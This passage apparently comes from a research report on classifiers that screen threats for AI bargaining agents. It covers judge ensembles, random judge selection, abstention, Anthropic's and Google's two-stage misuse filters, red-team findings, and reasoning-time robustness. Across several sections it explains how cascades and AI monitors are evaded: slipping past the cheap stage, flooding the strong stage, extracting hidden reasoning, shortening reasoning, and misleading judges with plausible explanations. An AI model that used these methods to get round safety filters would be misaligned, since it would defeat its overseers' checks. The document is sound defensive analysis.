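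*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and by the formula above, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. At this correlation, two judges that each miss 10% of threats would both miss the same 6%.

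In the same experiment, mistakes were about as correlated among leading models from different providers as among Google's Gemini models. Giving one model two differently worded prompts also did not reliably produce different mistakes.

Weaker models made different mistakes from the leading ones. The correlation between a leading model's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time. On the main dataset, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for a majority vote of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a second dataset, where the leading models did much worse, the mixed group was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. A bad judge would do more harm with a veto than with one vote among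 eleven, because it could turn away many honest counterparties by itself.

These experiments show how much the models' mistakes overlap on ordinary questions. None of them involved threats or a counterparty searching for errors. A threatener would start with the 5% of items that fooled all nine of Kohli's judges.

### Choosing a judge at random

A company can also pick one judge at random for each message. The idea comes from game theory, where choosing among actions with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who always shows heads will lose to anyone who notices, but a player who chooses at random wins half the time, whatever the opponent knows.

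Suppose a company has three judges, and each has some wording that fools only that judge. If the company always uses the same judge, a threatener with a copy of it can send the wording that fools it and succeed every time. If the company picks a judge at random for each message, any one of these wordings passes only a third of the time, even if the threatener has copies of all three judges.

She can also send the same message again. If five tries are free, the chance that at least one passes is

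1 − (2/3)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 87%

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "nag factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They compared randomized image classifiers with versions that made the random choices once and then reused them. On a single try, the random and fixed versions of a classifier are equally likely to be wrong on average. On repeated tries with the same image, the fixed version always gives the same answer, while the random version has a new chance to make a mistake each time.

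They also tested whether three published defenses worked because of their randomness. Two did about as well when their random choices were fixed. The third classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh random noise and 67% with one fixed pattern, but alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%. Most of the protection therefore came from other parts of the defenses.

### When a random judge deters

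Lucas and colleagues assume that attempts are cheap and carry no risk. The running example shows how much this matters. A threatener has a message that fools one of three judges, each attempt costs her $20, and success brings $10,000. Against a fixed judge that the message fools, her profit is $9,980. With a random judge, it depends on what follows a caught attempt:

| After a caught attempt | Expected profit |
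|---|---|
| Nothing happens and she can keep trying | $9,940 |
| She pays $100 and can keep trying | $9,740 |
| Talks end after the fifth caught attempt | About $8,630 |
| Talks end after the first caught attempt | About $3,310 |
| She pays $5,000 and can keep trying | −$60 |

When retries are free, randomness costs her only $40. She expects only two failures before she succeeds, so the $100 penalty that made searching unprofitable at a 1% pass rate hardly matters here. The penalty would have to be nearly $5,000 to deter her.

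Ending talks after one caught attempt removes about two-thirds of her profit. This deters her only if finding the message and obtaining copies of the judges cost her more than $3,310. Giving each of the three judges a veto would stop this message, since two of them recognize it. The main advantage of a random draw is that the company runs one judge instead of three, which is a small saving when $10,000 is at stake.

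A company could instead pick one judge at random for each counterparty and keep it for the whole negotiation. Resending an identical message would then be useless, and a message that fooled one copy of the agent would fool only about a third of the others. But a threatener could still reword her message until it got past her judge, or return under another name to be assigned a new one.

### The case for randomized classifiers

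Theorists disagree about whether a randomized classifier can beat every fixed one. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues argue that it can in *Randomization matters* (2020). In their model, an attacker makes small changes to inputs such as images to get them misclassified, and incurs a small penalty for each input she changes. The defender finds the best attack on an existing classifier, trains a second classifier to resist that attack, and chooses between the two at random. With suitable probabilities, the mixture does better than the original classifier when each faces the attack that works best against it.

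In a small example of how mixing classifiers can help, eight attacks succeed against the original classifier. Retraining it prevents five of them but creates four new ones, leaving seven. If the defender instead chooses between two classifiers at random with equal probability, two of the old attacks always succeed, while the other six and three new ones succeed half the time. The expected total is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5. In an experiment on a standard set of small images, the mixture classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained on attacks. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) adds that if both sides may randomize, there is always a pair of strategies from which neither can gain much by changing.

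Randomness can also discourage people from disguising themselves at all. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) uses the same kind of model as the lending example in the last section, in which the classifier's owner moves first. Suppose half of all applicants have a score of 1 and are unqualified, and the other half have a score of 2 and are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If the owner accepts only people with a score of 2, the unqualified applicants all raise their scores and are accepted, so half of the decisions are wrong. No other fixed rule does better.

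If the owner instead accepts everyone with a score of 2 and half of those with a score of 1, raising a score improves an applicant's chance by only 0.5. That is no more than the cost of raising it, so no applicant does. All qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones get in, and 75% of the decisions are correct. Geary and Gouk (2025) show more generally in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* that the best randomized classifier in such models is never worse than the best fixed one and is sometimes better.

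This method works only if disguising a threat costs a lot compared with what people gain from it. If rewording a threat costs $20 and getting it past the classifier is worth $10,000, rewording is pointless only when it raises the chance of passing by at most 0.2 percentage points. The classifier would then have to treat obvious and well-disguised threats almost identically, so it could hardly stop obvious threats without also rejecting offers that resemble disguised ones.

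The owner must also keep its promise to randomize. Once applicants have left their scores unchanged, the owner could make every decision correctly by accepting only those with a score of 2. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a randomized rule beats every fixed rule in their model, its owner is tempted to abandon it in this way. They suggest that an owner may find it easier to commit to receiving less precise information than to ignore information it already has.

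### The case for a fixed rule

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any randomized classifier with two labels, some fixed classifier does at least as well under attack. If one of three judges is drawn with equal chances, the fixed alternatives are to flag a message when at least one judge flags it, when at least two do, or when all three do. Under attack, the random draw's error rate equals the average of these three rules' error rates, so the best of the three rules does at least as well as the random draw.

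Take a threat that has a wording to fool each judge but none that fools two at once, and an honest offer that exactly one judge flags:

| Rule | The threat | The honest offer |
|---|---|---|
| One judge at random | Passes a third of the time | Flagged a third of the time |
| At least one judge must flag | Never passes | Always flagged |
| At least two must flag | Never passes | Never flagged |
| All three must flag | Always passes | Never flagged |

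In this case the majority vote makes no mistakes. But wording that fooled two judges would beat the majority vote every time and the random draw two-thirds of the time, and only a veto would stop it. The proof guarantees that one of the fixed rules is good enough but doesn't identify which, so the company has to test them against a counterparty who searches for wording that fools the judges.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also work out when a random draw beats the judges it draws from. For each threat, they define the matching penny gap as the share of judges that can each be fooled by some wording, minus the largest share that a single wording can fool at once. In the table's example, the gap is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, because every judge used alone would miss the threat, while a random draw would miss it only a third of the time. If one wording fools all three judges, the gap is zero and drawing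 at random gains nothing, so shared mistakes weaken random draws as well as votes.

### What divides the two sides

The results differ partly because they assume different attackers. In the proof by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, the attacker makes any change within her reach that raises the chance of an error. In Braverman and Garg's model, people weigh the improvement against its cost, so a random rule can make doing nothing their best choice. Pinot and colleagues also assume that attacks have a cost, but a small one. A threatener also weighs costs against gains, but with $10,000 at stake and $20 to reword a message, she will usually behave like the attacker in Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' proof.

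Whether a random draw beats a fixed classifier also depends on which fixed classifiers the defender may use. A random draw can beat each of three judges used alone and still lose to a vote among them. But a vote requires running every judge on every message, and a badly designed combination can be less robust than each of its members, as *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) shows for classifiers that average their scores. A random draw is never worse than its worst member, so it is safer for a company that has not tested its voting rule. A veto, which flags a message if any judge does, is equally safe against misses but increases false alarms.

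The proof in favor of fixed rules covers only two labels. With more than two, a randomized classifier can sometimes beat every fixed one, and *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) investigates when. A threat classifier that can also abstain has three possible answers, so the proof does not settle whether randomness would help it.

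In all of these models, a randomized classifier is scored by its average result on one attempt. Retries strengthen the case for a fixed rule, because a threatener can repeat the same attempt until a random draw favors them, which doesn't work against a fixed vote. A well-tested vote or veto is therefore the better choice for an ordinary threat classifier with two labels and a counterparty who can try again.

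### Inconsistent rulings

Choosing a judge at random also puts more honest counterparties at risk of refusal. Suppose each of three judges flags 2% of honest offers, and their errors are independent. A company that always uses one judge refuses the same 2%. If it draws a judge at random, it still refuses 2% on average, but nearly 6% of honest offers now have some chance of refusal, and two suppliers who send identical offers can get different answers.

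Honest counterparties already have few examples to learn from, as the last section described, and choosing judges at random makes each example less informative. A supplier whose offer the agent refuses may remove a sentence about a deadline, resend the offer and get through. It will conclude that the deadline was the problem, when a different judge read the second message. Resending the original offer might also have worked, unless the company ends talks after one flag to stop threateners from resending their messages.

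Large penalties would be worse, because honest counterparties flagged by mistake would also pay them. In the running example, the penalty had to be about $5,000 per caught attempt for a randomly chosen judge to deter a threatener. At that rate, the 198 honest counterparties that the first section's classifier wrongly flags would pay $990,000 in total.

The law may also rule out random decisions in some settings. Braverman and Garg mention rules that require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) likewise recommends that a classifier used for critical decisions always give the same input the same label. Its method makes several random draws in advance, keeps them, and labels every input by a majority vote among the resulting classifiers. A company could similarly choose a panel of judges at random once and use that panel for every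 message.

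## Abstention and escalation: what a two-stage misuse filter shows

Every judge in the last section had to label each message a threat or an offer, even in doubtful cases. A designer can instead let the classifier abstain, which leaves a doubtful message unlabeled and triggers a fixed fallback, such as refusing. The classifier can also escalate the message to a slower or more capable decision-maker. AI companies already use escalation to screen requests for dangerous content, and outsiders have spent thousands of hours trying to get past their filters.

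### What a reject option can guarantee

Guarantees about classifiers usually assume that new inputs resemble the training examples, but an adversary can send something else. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee that holds whatever the adversary sends, provided the classifier may abstain (a "reject option").

In this model, a classifier first learns from *n* labeled examples. An adversary who knows the classifier and the whole method then replaces as many of *n* new messages as she likes. Finally, the owner looks at all the new messages together, without labels, and decides which ones the classifier should skip.

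To decide when to abstain, the owner searches for a rival classifier that agrees with the original on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the new messages. The owner can't tell from the training examples which of the two is right, so the owner abstains wherever they disagree. The search continues until no rival disagrees with the original on more than a small share of the remaining messages. The correct rule is one of the possible rivals, so the search can't stop while the original is still making many mistakes on those messages. Ordinary messages mostly keep their labels because they resemble the training examples, on which the method never abstains.

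With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the classifier mislabels at most a share *ε* of the new messages. It also abstains on at most a share *ε* of the ordinary messages that would have arrived without the adversary, where

*ε* = √((2*d*/*n*) log<sub>2</sub> 2*n*) + (1/*n*) log<sub>2</sub>(1/*δ*)

Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures the variety of rules the classifier could have learned. For a very simple classifier with *d* = 10, getting *ε* down to 1% takes about 4.6 million labeled examples and the same number of new messages. A language model can represent so many rules that the formula would give a useless bound above 100%.

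The drawback is that nothing limits how often the classifier abstains on messages the adversary has changed. If she replaces 30% of the messages, the classifier may have to abstain on all of those. Honest counterparties could have the same effect by starting to write about a new kind of contract.

The guarantee also assumes that one fixed rule gives the correct label for every message. Alice's message about negative ads breaks this assumption because the same words can be a threat or an offer. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best available rule is wrong about a share *η* of messages, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions much below *√η*. Making the best rule's errors a hundred times rarer therefore lowers this limit only tenfold.

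The guarantee also covers only the share of errors among all messages. In the first section's table, 100 of 10,000 messages are threats, so a classifier that missed all 100 would have an error rate of only 1%.

The method needs a whole batch of messages because a misleading message may look ordinary on its own but stands out when an adversary repeats it. In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues repeated the letters that a classifier got wrong, and a simple version of their method rejected mostly those. A bargaining agent usually has to answer messages one at a time. Its owner could still examine each day's messages together and find wording that several threateners share, but some deals would already be done.

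### Spotting an attack is nearly as hard as reading it correctly

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference in difficulty between abstaining and labeling is smaller than it seems. Abstaining sounds easier because the classifier only has to detect that something is wrong.

Suppose a detector labels a message correctly and, if an adversary changes up to ten words, either still gives the right label or abstains. Tramèr shows how to turn this detector into a classifier that never abstains and is right whenever the adversary changes up to five words. If the detector abstains on an altered message, the classifier tries every version that differs from it by at most five words until the detector accepts one, and uses that label.

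At least one such version exists, because the original message is within five words. Any version the detector accepts is at most ten words from the original, so its label is right. For a similar reason, a code that can detect ten errors in a transmission can correct five.

Trying every version would take far too long, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Other researchers later broke many of these detectors completely.

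The two results are compatible because they assume different orders of moves. Tramèr's detector is fixed before the adversary chooses her changes, while the owner in Goldwasser and colleagues' model decides what to skip after seeing those changes. A company that wants to benefit from abstention therefore has to keep examining incoming messages. Adding an "unsure" label to a fixed classifier adds little protection against a threatener who can search for messages that get past it.

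### Abstaining is not neutral in a negotiation

Abstention adds something only if the bargaining agent uses the pause to find out more. The agent still has to act when its classifier abstains, and the fallback decides who benefits. Refusing every doubtful message has the same effect as labeling it a threat, and weighing every doubtful message as an offer has the same effect as letting it pass. A two-label classifier with a different threshold would give the same result in either case.

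If nothing more is available, the better fallback depends on how many doubtful messages are threats. Let *r* be that share, *M* the harm from a miss and *V* the value of a lost deal. Refusing is better when

*rM* > (1 − *r*)*V*

With *r* at 10%, refusing is the better fallback only if a miss does more than nine times as much harm as a lost deal. But threateners can raise *r*, the share of threats among doubtful messages. If they learn that the agent weighs doubtful messages as offers, they only need to word a threat so that it creates doubt, rather than so that it passes for an offer. *r* then rises until refusing becomes the better fallback, and honest counterparties with unclear messages lose their deals.

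Silence can also count as an answer. In a contract renewal, the old terms may continue if nobody responds, which benefits the side they favor.

A deadline lets the counterparty decide when the fallback applies. Honest offers often have deadlines too, so a threatener can set one shorter than the time the agent needs to investigate. If the agent then relies on its quick label, the threatener has avoided the investigation. If the agent refuses when time runs out, the threatener gains nothing from the deadline, but a supplier with a real Friday deadline loses the sale.

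The agent can reduce this damage by announcing in advance how long it needs to answer a doubtful message and that it will refuse anything it has to decide sooner. Honest counterparties can then allow enough time. The announcement will not help with deadlines that nobody controls, such as the closing time of a market.

### How Anthropic's two-stage filter works

Companies usually send a doubtful message to a better classifier. The best-documented example is the filter that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built at Anthropic and describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It is meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from the company's Claude models. "Constitutional" refers to a "constitution", a written set of rules from which the researchers generate training examples.

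The previous generation had one classifier for users' requests and another for the model's answers. Attackers got past it because some answers look harmless without the request. The researchers therefore switched to an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request while the model is still writing. This made attacks harder but increased the computation the filter needs by 50%.

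To save compute, the two-stage misuse filter screens all traffic with a lightweight classifier and sends only what it flags to a stronger one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because flagged traffic gets a second check instead of a refusal. In the initial version, the first classifier was a language model about a third the size of the second, and it flagged about 10% of traffic. It accounted for 77% of the total compute because it had to process everything.

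The final version replaces that model with a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses what the protected model has already computed. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also reads the exchange. The final score weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%.

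A bargaining agent could use the same design. A probe inside the agent would read the same internal activity that leads the agent to give in, so it might detect a threat that the agent recognizes but a separate small classifier would miss. Nobody has published a test of this for threats.

### What the testers found

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each version and try to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted it as a serious failure when a method got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

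| Filter | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | Serious failures found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final filter uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. Part of that reduction came from newer, more efficient models. The first cascade reduced compute 5.4-fold, and its new strong stage would have reduced it threefold by itself.

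The researchers measured the final refusal rate by running the filter on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the strong stage, and the filter would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic had reported a refusal rate of 0.38% for its original system, but the rebuilt version in the table refused only 0.073%, so the improvement over the most comparable filter is small.

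Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final filter and found one serious failure, which took 30 hours. They found no method that answered all eight questions at half the detail. The cost savings are well established, but the gain in security is less certain because the counts are so small. 198,000 attempts would still produce at most one serious failure about 48% of the time if the final filter were no better than the first cascade, and about 12% of the time if it were no better than the previous generation.

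Paid testers had found no method for getting answers to all the questions despite the first cascade, but experts outside the paid program found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A company that relied only on the paid testers would have overestimated its security.

These hours give a rough idea of the cost of searching for wording that works. At a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, 1,736 hours cost about $87,000. One $10,000 concession would not cover that, but nine would if the same wording kept working. The successful tester spent only 30 hours, or $1,500, but nobody could have known in advance which tester would succeed.

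A threatener's task is easier than a tester's in one way, because she needs only one message that works once, not a method that works on most of eight different questions. Threats are also harder to judge than weapons instructions. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, while a threat can have the same wording as a harmless message. A threat filter that refused only 0.05% of honest offers would probably miss many more threats than Anthropic's filter misses weapons questions.

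### Google's cascade for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes filters built at Google to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This problem is closer to telling threats from offers, because such requests closely resemble ordinary questions from programmers and people who defend computer systems.

Google's cascade has two thresholds. A probe passes everything that scores below the lower one, flags everything above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. This takes fewer language model calls than Anthropic's filter, which sends every suspicious exchange to a stronger second stage that can correct the probe's false alarms. The drawback is that Google's language model can't correct a false alarm that scores above the upper threshold, because it never reviews those cases.

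Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone. One version of the two-stage filter did better than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Because real attacks are rare, the researchers gave false alarms on everyday requests heavy weight in the error rate. Sending more requests to the language model eventually made the results worse.

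The classifiers made many more errors on difficult cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of harmless security questions written to resemble attacks, and the probe the researchers selected flagged 7%. Gemini missed 21% of the requests an AI attacker designed to get past the filter, and the probe missed 42%. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

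### Threats that never reach the strong stage

Both companies' cascades share a weakness, because a threat that scores low enough in the first stage never reaches the stronger second stage. Under the veto in the last section, a threatener had to fool every judge. She can get through a cascade by fooling either stage, much as she could by fooling one judge when all judges must flag a message.

The running example shows what this costs the defender. Suppose a strong stage that misses 1% of threats is good enough to deter a threatener who wants $10,000, and the company puts a cheap stage in front of it. If their errors are independent, the search cost changes as follows:

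| Share of threats the cheap stage misses | Share that get through | Search cost |
|---|---|---|
| No cheap stage | 1% | $11,900 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | $10,820 |
| 1% | 2.0% | $5,930 |
| 5% | 6.0% | $1,920 |

The cheap stage has to miss fewer than about 0.2% of her attempts, or searching becomes profitable. (Correlated errors, which weaken a veto, do less damage in a cascade, because a threat that fools both stages would have got past either one.)

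Small classifiers can be much worse than that. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) compared detectors for Singapore's public service chatbots on 159 attacks and 770 harmless messages. PromptGuard, a small classifier, took 0.04 seconds per message and caught 16% of the attacks. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a light language model, took 1.5 seconds and caught 87%. If the language model checked only the messages PromptGuard flagged at these settings, the two together could catch at most 16% of the attacks. Lowering PromptGuard's threshold would send more attacks to the language model, along with more harmless messages.

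An adversary can also manipulate which model or expert makes the decision. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes attacks that change an input so the system sends it to an expert of the attacker's choice, such as a partner who earns a fee for each case. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) describes attackers who steer inputs to the weaker model in a cascade because it is easier to fool. A threatener has the same reason to keep her messages from reaching the stronger stage.

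Anthropic's researchers set the cheap stage of their first cascade so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests. This protects against known attacks but gives no assurance about new ones. A company can also send the strong stage a random share of the messages the cheap stage doesn't flag. These random checks do little against a single large threat but much more against reused wording. If the company checks 10% of these messages, a given threat has a 90% chance of going unchecked, but if a threatener uses the same wording 20 times, there is an 88% chance that the strong stage checks it at least once.

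### Does longer thinking help?

The strong stage can be a larger model, or the same model with more time to reason before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested the value of extra reasoning time against attacks. They varied how much reasoning was done by o1-preview and o1-mini, early models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They did not train the models to resist the attacks.

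Many of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one set, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text in which an attacker tried to make it give a different answer. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained hidden instructions. More reasoning made most of these attacks succeed less often, in many cases almost never. Stronger attacks required more reasoning to defeat. On a few tasks, a little extra reasoning at first made the attacks succeed more often, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

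For harmful requests, more reasoning helped against a collection of known jailbreaks. But an AI attacker that could revise its request up to 25 times succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model thought. It often found a version that did not clearly break the rules. The researchers compare the model to a judge and its rules to the law. More time helps a judge apply a clear law reliably, but it does not settle what an unclear law means.

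They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. An attacker needed 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three middle levels were nearly the same, at 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9. Attacks found at other levels worked 36% of the time against the lowest level and 19% against the highest.

Doubling the number of attempts would not deter the threatener in the running example. Including penalties, 11 attempts cost her $1,220 and 22.6 attempts cost about $2,610. Both are well below the $10,000 she hopes to win.

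Attackers can target the amount of reasoning a model does. Zaremba and colleagues found an attack that made the models think less than usual, which made them easier to mislead, especially o1-mini. A monitor can detect this by looking for unusually short reasoning. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in an unproductive line of thought. A company can expect a higher reasoning setting to help on average, but it shouldn't treat long reasoning as evidence that the verdict is sound.

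### Later experiments on reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 12 open models. Extra reasoning again helped when the instructions were explicit. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with a budget of 100 tokens (pieces of text) and about 75% with 16,000. Extra reasoning made almost no difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

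Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning is riskier when an adversary can see it, because each extra step is another chance to reveal something useful. In one model, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. They note that this matters little if the attacker cares only about the final answer. It could matter a lot for a threat classifier, because a threatener could see in the reasoning exactly which phrase aroused suspicion. Hiding the reasoning helps, but in a public competition, attackers extracted hidden reasoning from each of two OpenAI models at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

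A strong stage that can use tools while it reasons also risks taking unsafe actions. Checking whether Alice's ads would pay for themselves, for example, might require a search or a message to a third party. When Wu and colleagues simulated such tools, one model's rate of avoiding unsafe actions fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning grew longer.

In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report that extra reasoning mainly helps models that are already fairly robust. They tested image-reading models against attackers who had full knowledge of the model and could adjust the images. An instruction to ignore text in the image made the attack much harder against a model with extensive training on attacked images, but easier against a model without such training. They suggest this is because a model can apply a rule only to an input it has understood. If a disguise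 keeps the strong stage from detecting the harm in a message, giving it more time to apply the baseline test will not help.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) raise a more basic challenge in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* by asking whether models deliberate about safety at all. They trained a simple probe to predict, from a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, whether it would refuse. Across four open models, the probe was right about 76% to 88% of the time, weighting refusals and compliances equally. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning, and passages that seemed to weigh both sides mostly came after the decision was settled.

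They then compared each model's decisions with and without reasoning. Between 70% and 97% of requests got the same decision. With reasoning, three of the four models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth refused both more often. Reasoning therefore worked like a change of threshold, reducing either misses or false alarms while increasing the other.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ri and colleagues studied harmful and harmless requests, and the other experiments also found little or no benefit against adaptive attackers on that kind of task. The benefits appeared when the model had a precise rule and everything it needed to apply it. The baseline test gives a threat classifier a fairly precise rule, but the classifier often lacks the facts to apply it. Longer thinking could help it recognize that a notice about "policy" describes harm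 the sender would inflict, or that a supplier's stated reason contradicts an earlier message, but it can't reveal whether Alice planned her ads before she wrote. All of these models are also older or smaller than the best ones now available, which may make better use of longer thinking.

### Flooding the strong stage

Escalation gives a counterparty some control over how the agent spends its time and money. *When Efficiency Backfires* warns that attackers can write inputs that repeatedly trigger the expensive model in a cascade, until the service slows down for everyone. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) describes a related attack in which flat-fee subscribers make a model reason at great length at the provider's expense.

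A counterparty can double the strong stage's work with a small amount of extra traffic. If an agent receives 10,000 messages and escalates 5.5% of them, as Anthropic's filter does, the strong stage handles 550. Adding 550 doubtful messages doubles that number but increases total traffic by only 5.5%. The added messages can be honest offers with awkward wording. The strong stage eventually clears these, so the penalties that discourage searching never apply.

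The flooder's gain depends on what the agent does with doubtful messages when the strong stage is busy. If the agent passes them, she can send a real threat while the queue is full. If it refuses them, her threat fails, but she can make the agent turn away her competitors' offers. She may also gain if the company responds to rising costs by escalating less, since more threats then need to get past only the cheap stage.

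If the strong stage is made of language models, the company can usually handle more messages by paying for more computing, and a few cents per message matters little when $10,000 is at stake. A flood of doubtful messages is more dangerous if the last stage is a person. In either case, the company can limit how many doubtful messages each counterparty may have waiting, so that someone who floods the queue mainly delays her own business. This works only if she cannot easily return under other names.

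### Misleading the strong stage

A threatener who can't avoid the strong stage can try to persuade it that her message isn't a threat. Escalation may even give her the chance, because an agent that doubts a message will naturally ask the sender to explain it. An honest supplier needs that chance to explain, but a threatener can use it to give a plausible story about why she would have done the harmful thing anyway.

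Experiments on other tasks suggest that such stories work. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions involving images. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer made the judges about 13 percentage points less likely to reject it. Explanations designed to persuade worked no better on average than plain ones. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of even the answers they had labeled "definitely incorrect" without an explanation when one was attached. They accepted only 10% of these answers when the added text offered no support for the answer, so most of the change came from the explanation itself.

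If a threat classifier lost 37% of its correct flags in this way, its catch rate would fall from 95% to about 60%. The real loss could be larger, because a judge can in principle check an answer against the image, while a claim about what the sender would otherwise have done may leave nothing to check. It could also be smaller, because a threat classifier can be designed on the assumption that the sender is biased.

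Persuasive language can sway AI judges even on tasks with a provable answer. *Can You Trick the Grader?*, a 2025 paper on persuading AI judges, found that persuasive language in wrong solutions to math problems could raise the scores language models gave them, even when the judge compared two solutions side by side.

Ignoring all explanations would be safer against threateners but would make asking for them pointless. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same tension in models that help decide legal cases, which should respond to a compelling argument without being too easily swayed.

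One way to manage the tension is to have the strong stage judge the message twice, once with the sender's explanation and once without it. If the verdicts differ, the agent can ask for evidence it can verify, such as the other customer's order or an ad booking made before the negotiation began. A threatener can forge documents too, but that takes more effort than making up an explanation, and the agent can check a document with someone other than the sender.

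## Adversarial training: what Go programs show

A stronger second stage catches some of the threats that the first-stage classifier misses, but the first-stage classifier keeps making the same mistakes. Adversarial training is meant to remove those mistakes. The developer searches for messages that the classifier gets wrong, as a threatener would, and trains it on them with the correct labels. Adding rules to a prompt, as in one of the bargaining experiments above, is a lighter version of this.

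The best-documented case of adversarial training comes from the board game Go. Researchers attacked a superhuman program, and its developer trained it on the attacks. Researchers then trained new attackers and published how much compute each side had used.

### A search inside the training

Adversarial training is a problem for two players with opposite aims. One looks for the version of each message that the classifier gets most wrong. The other adjusts the classifier to do as well as possible on those versions. In symbols, the developer looks for the settings *θ* that achieve

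min<sub>*θ*</sub> average<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ max<sub>*x*′ in *R*(*x*)</sub> loss(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*′), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a message, *y* is its correct label, *R*(*x*) is the set of rewordings the search may try, and *f*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the classifier. The loss is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. The maximum is the inner search, and the minimum is the outer training step.

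Nobody can try every rewording, so developers alternate between a limited search and a little training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, did this with text classifiers. In each round, they altered 200 messages to fool the current model and added them to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 messages drawn partly from the pool and partly from ordinary data. The pool keeps old attacks in the training, and the ordinary messages help the model stay good at its normal task.

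For a threatener, the main effect is that known tricks stop working. In the running example, she spends $11,900 on average to find a wording that wins $10,000. If the wording works on ten recipients, she profits by about $88,000. If the company retrains its classifier after the first success, she has to pay for a new search each time and loses an average of $1,900 per search.

Retraining may also make the next search harder. If it halves the share of attempts that pass, from 1% to 0.5%, the search costs $23,900, and a wording has to work on three recipients to recover that cost. Both benefits depend on the company finding the wordings that work. When an agent mistakes a disguised threat for an offer, it leaves no record of a threat, so the company often has to search for such wordings itself.

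### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It looks ahead before each move, and users can set how many positions it examines. At 64 positions per move, it already plays better than any human.

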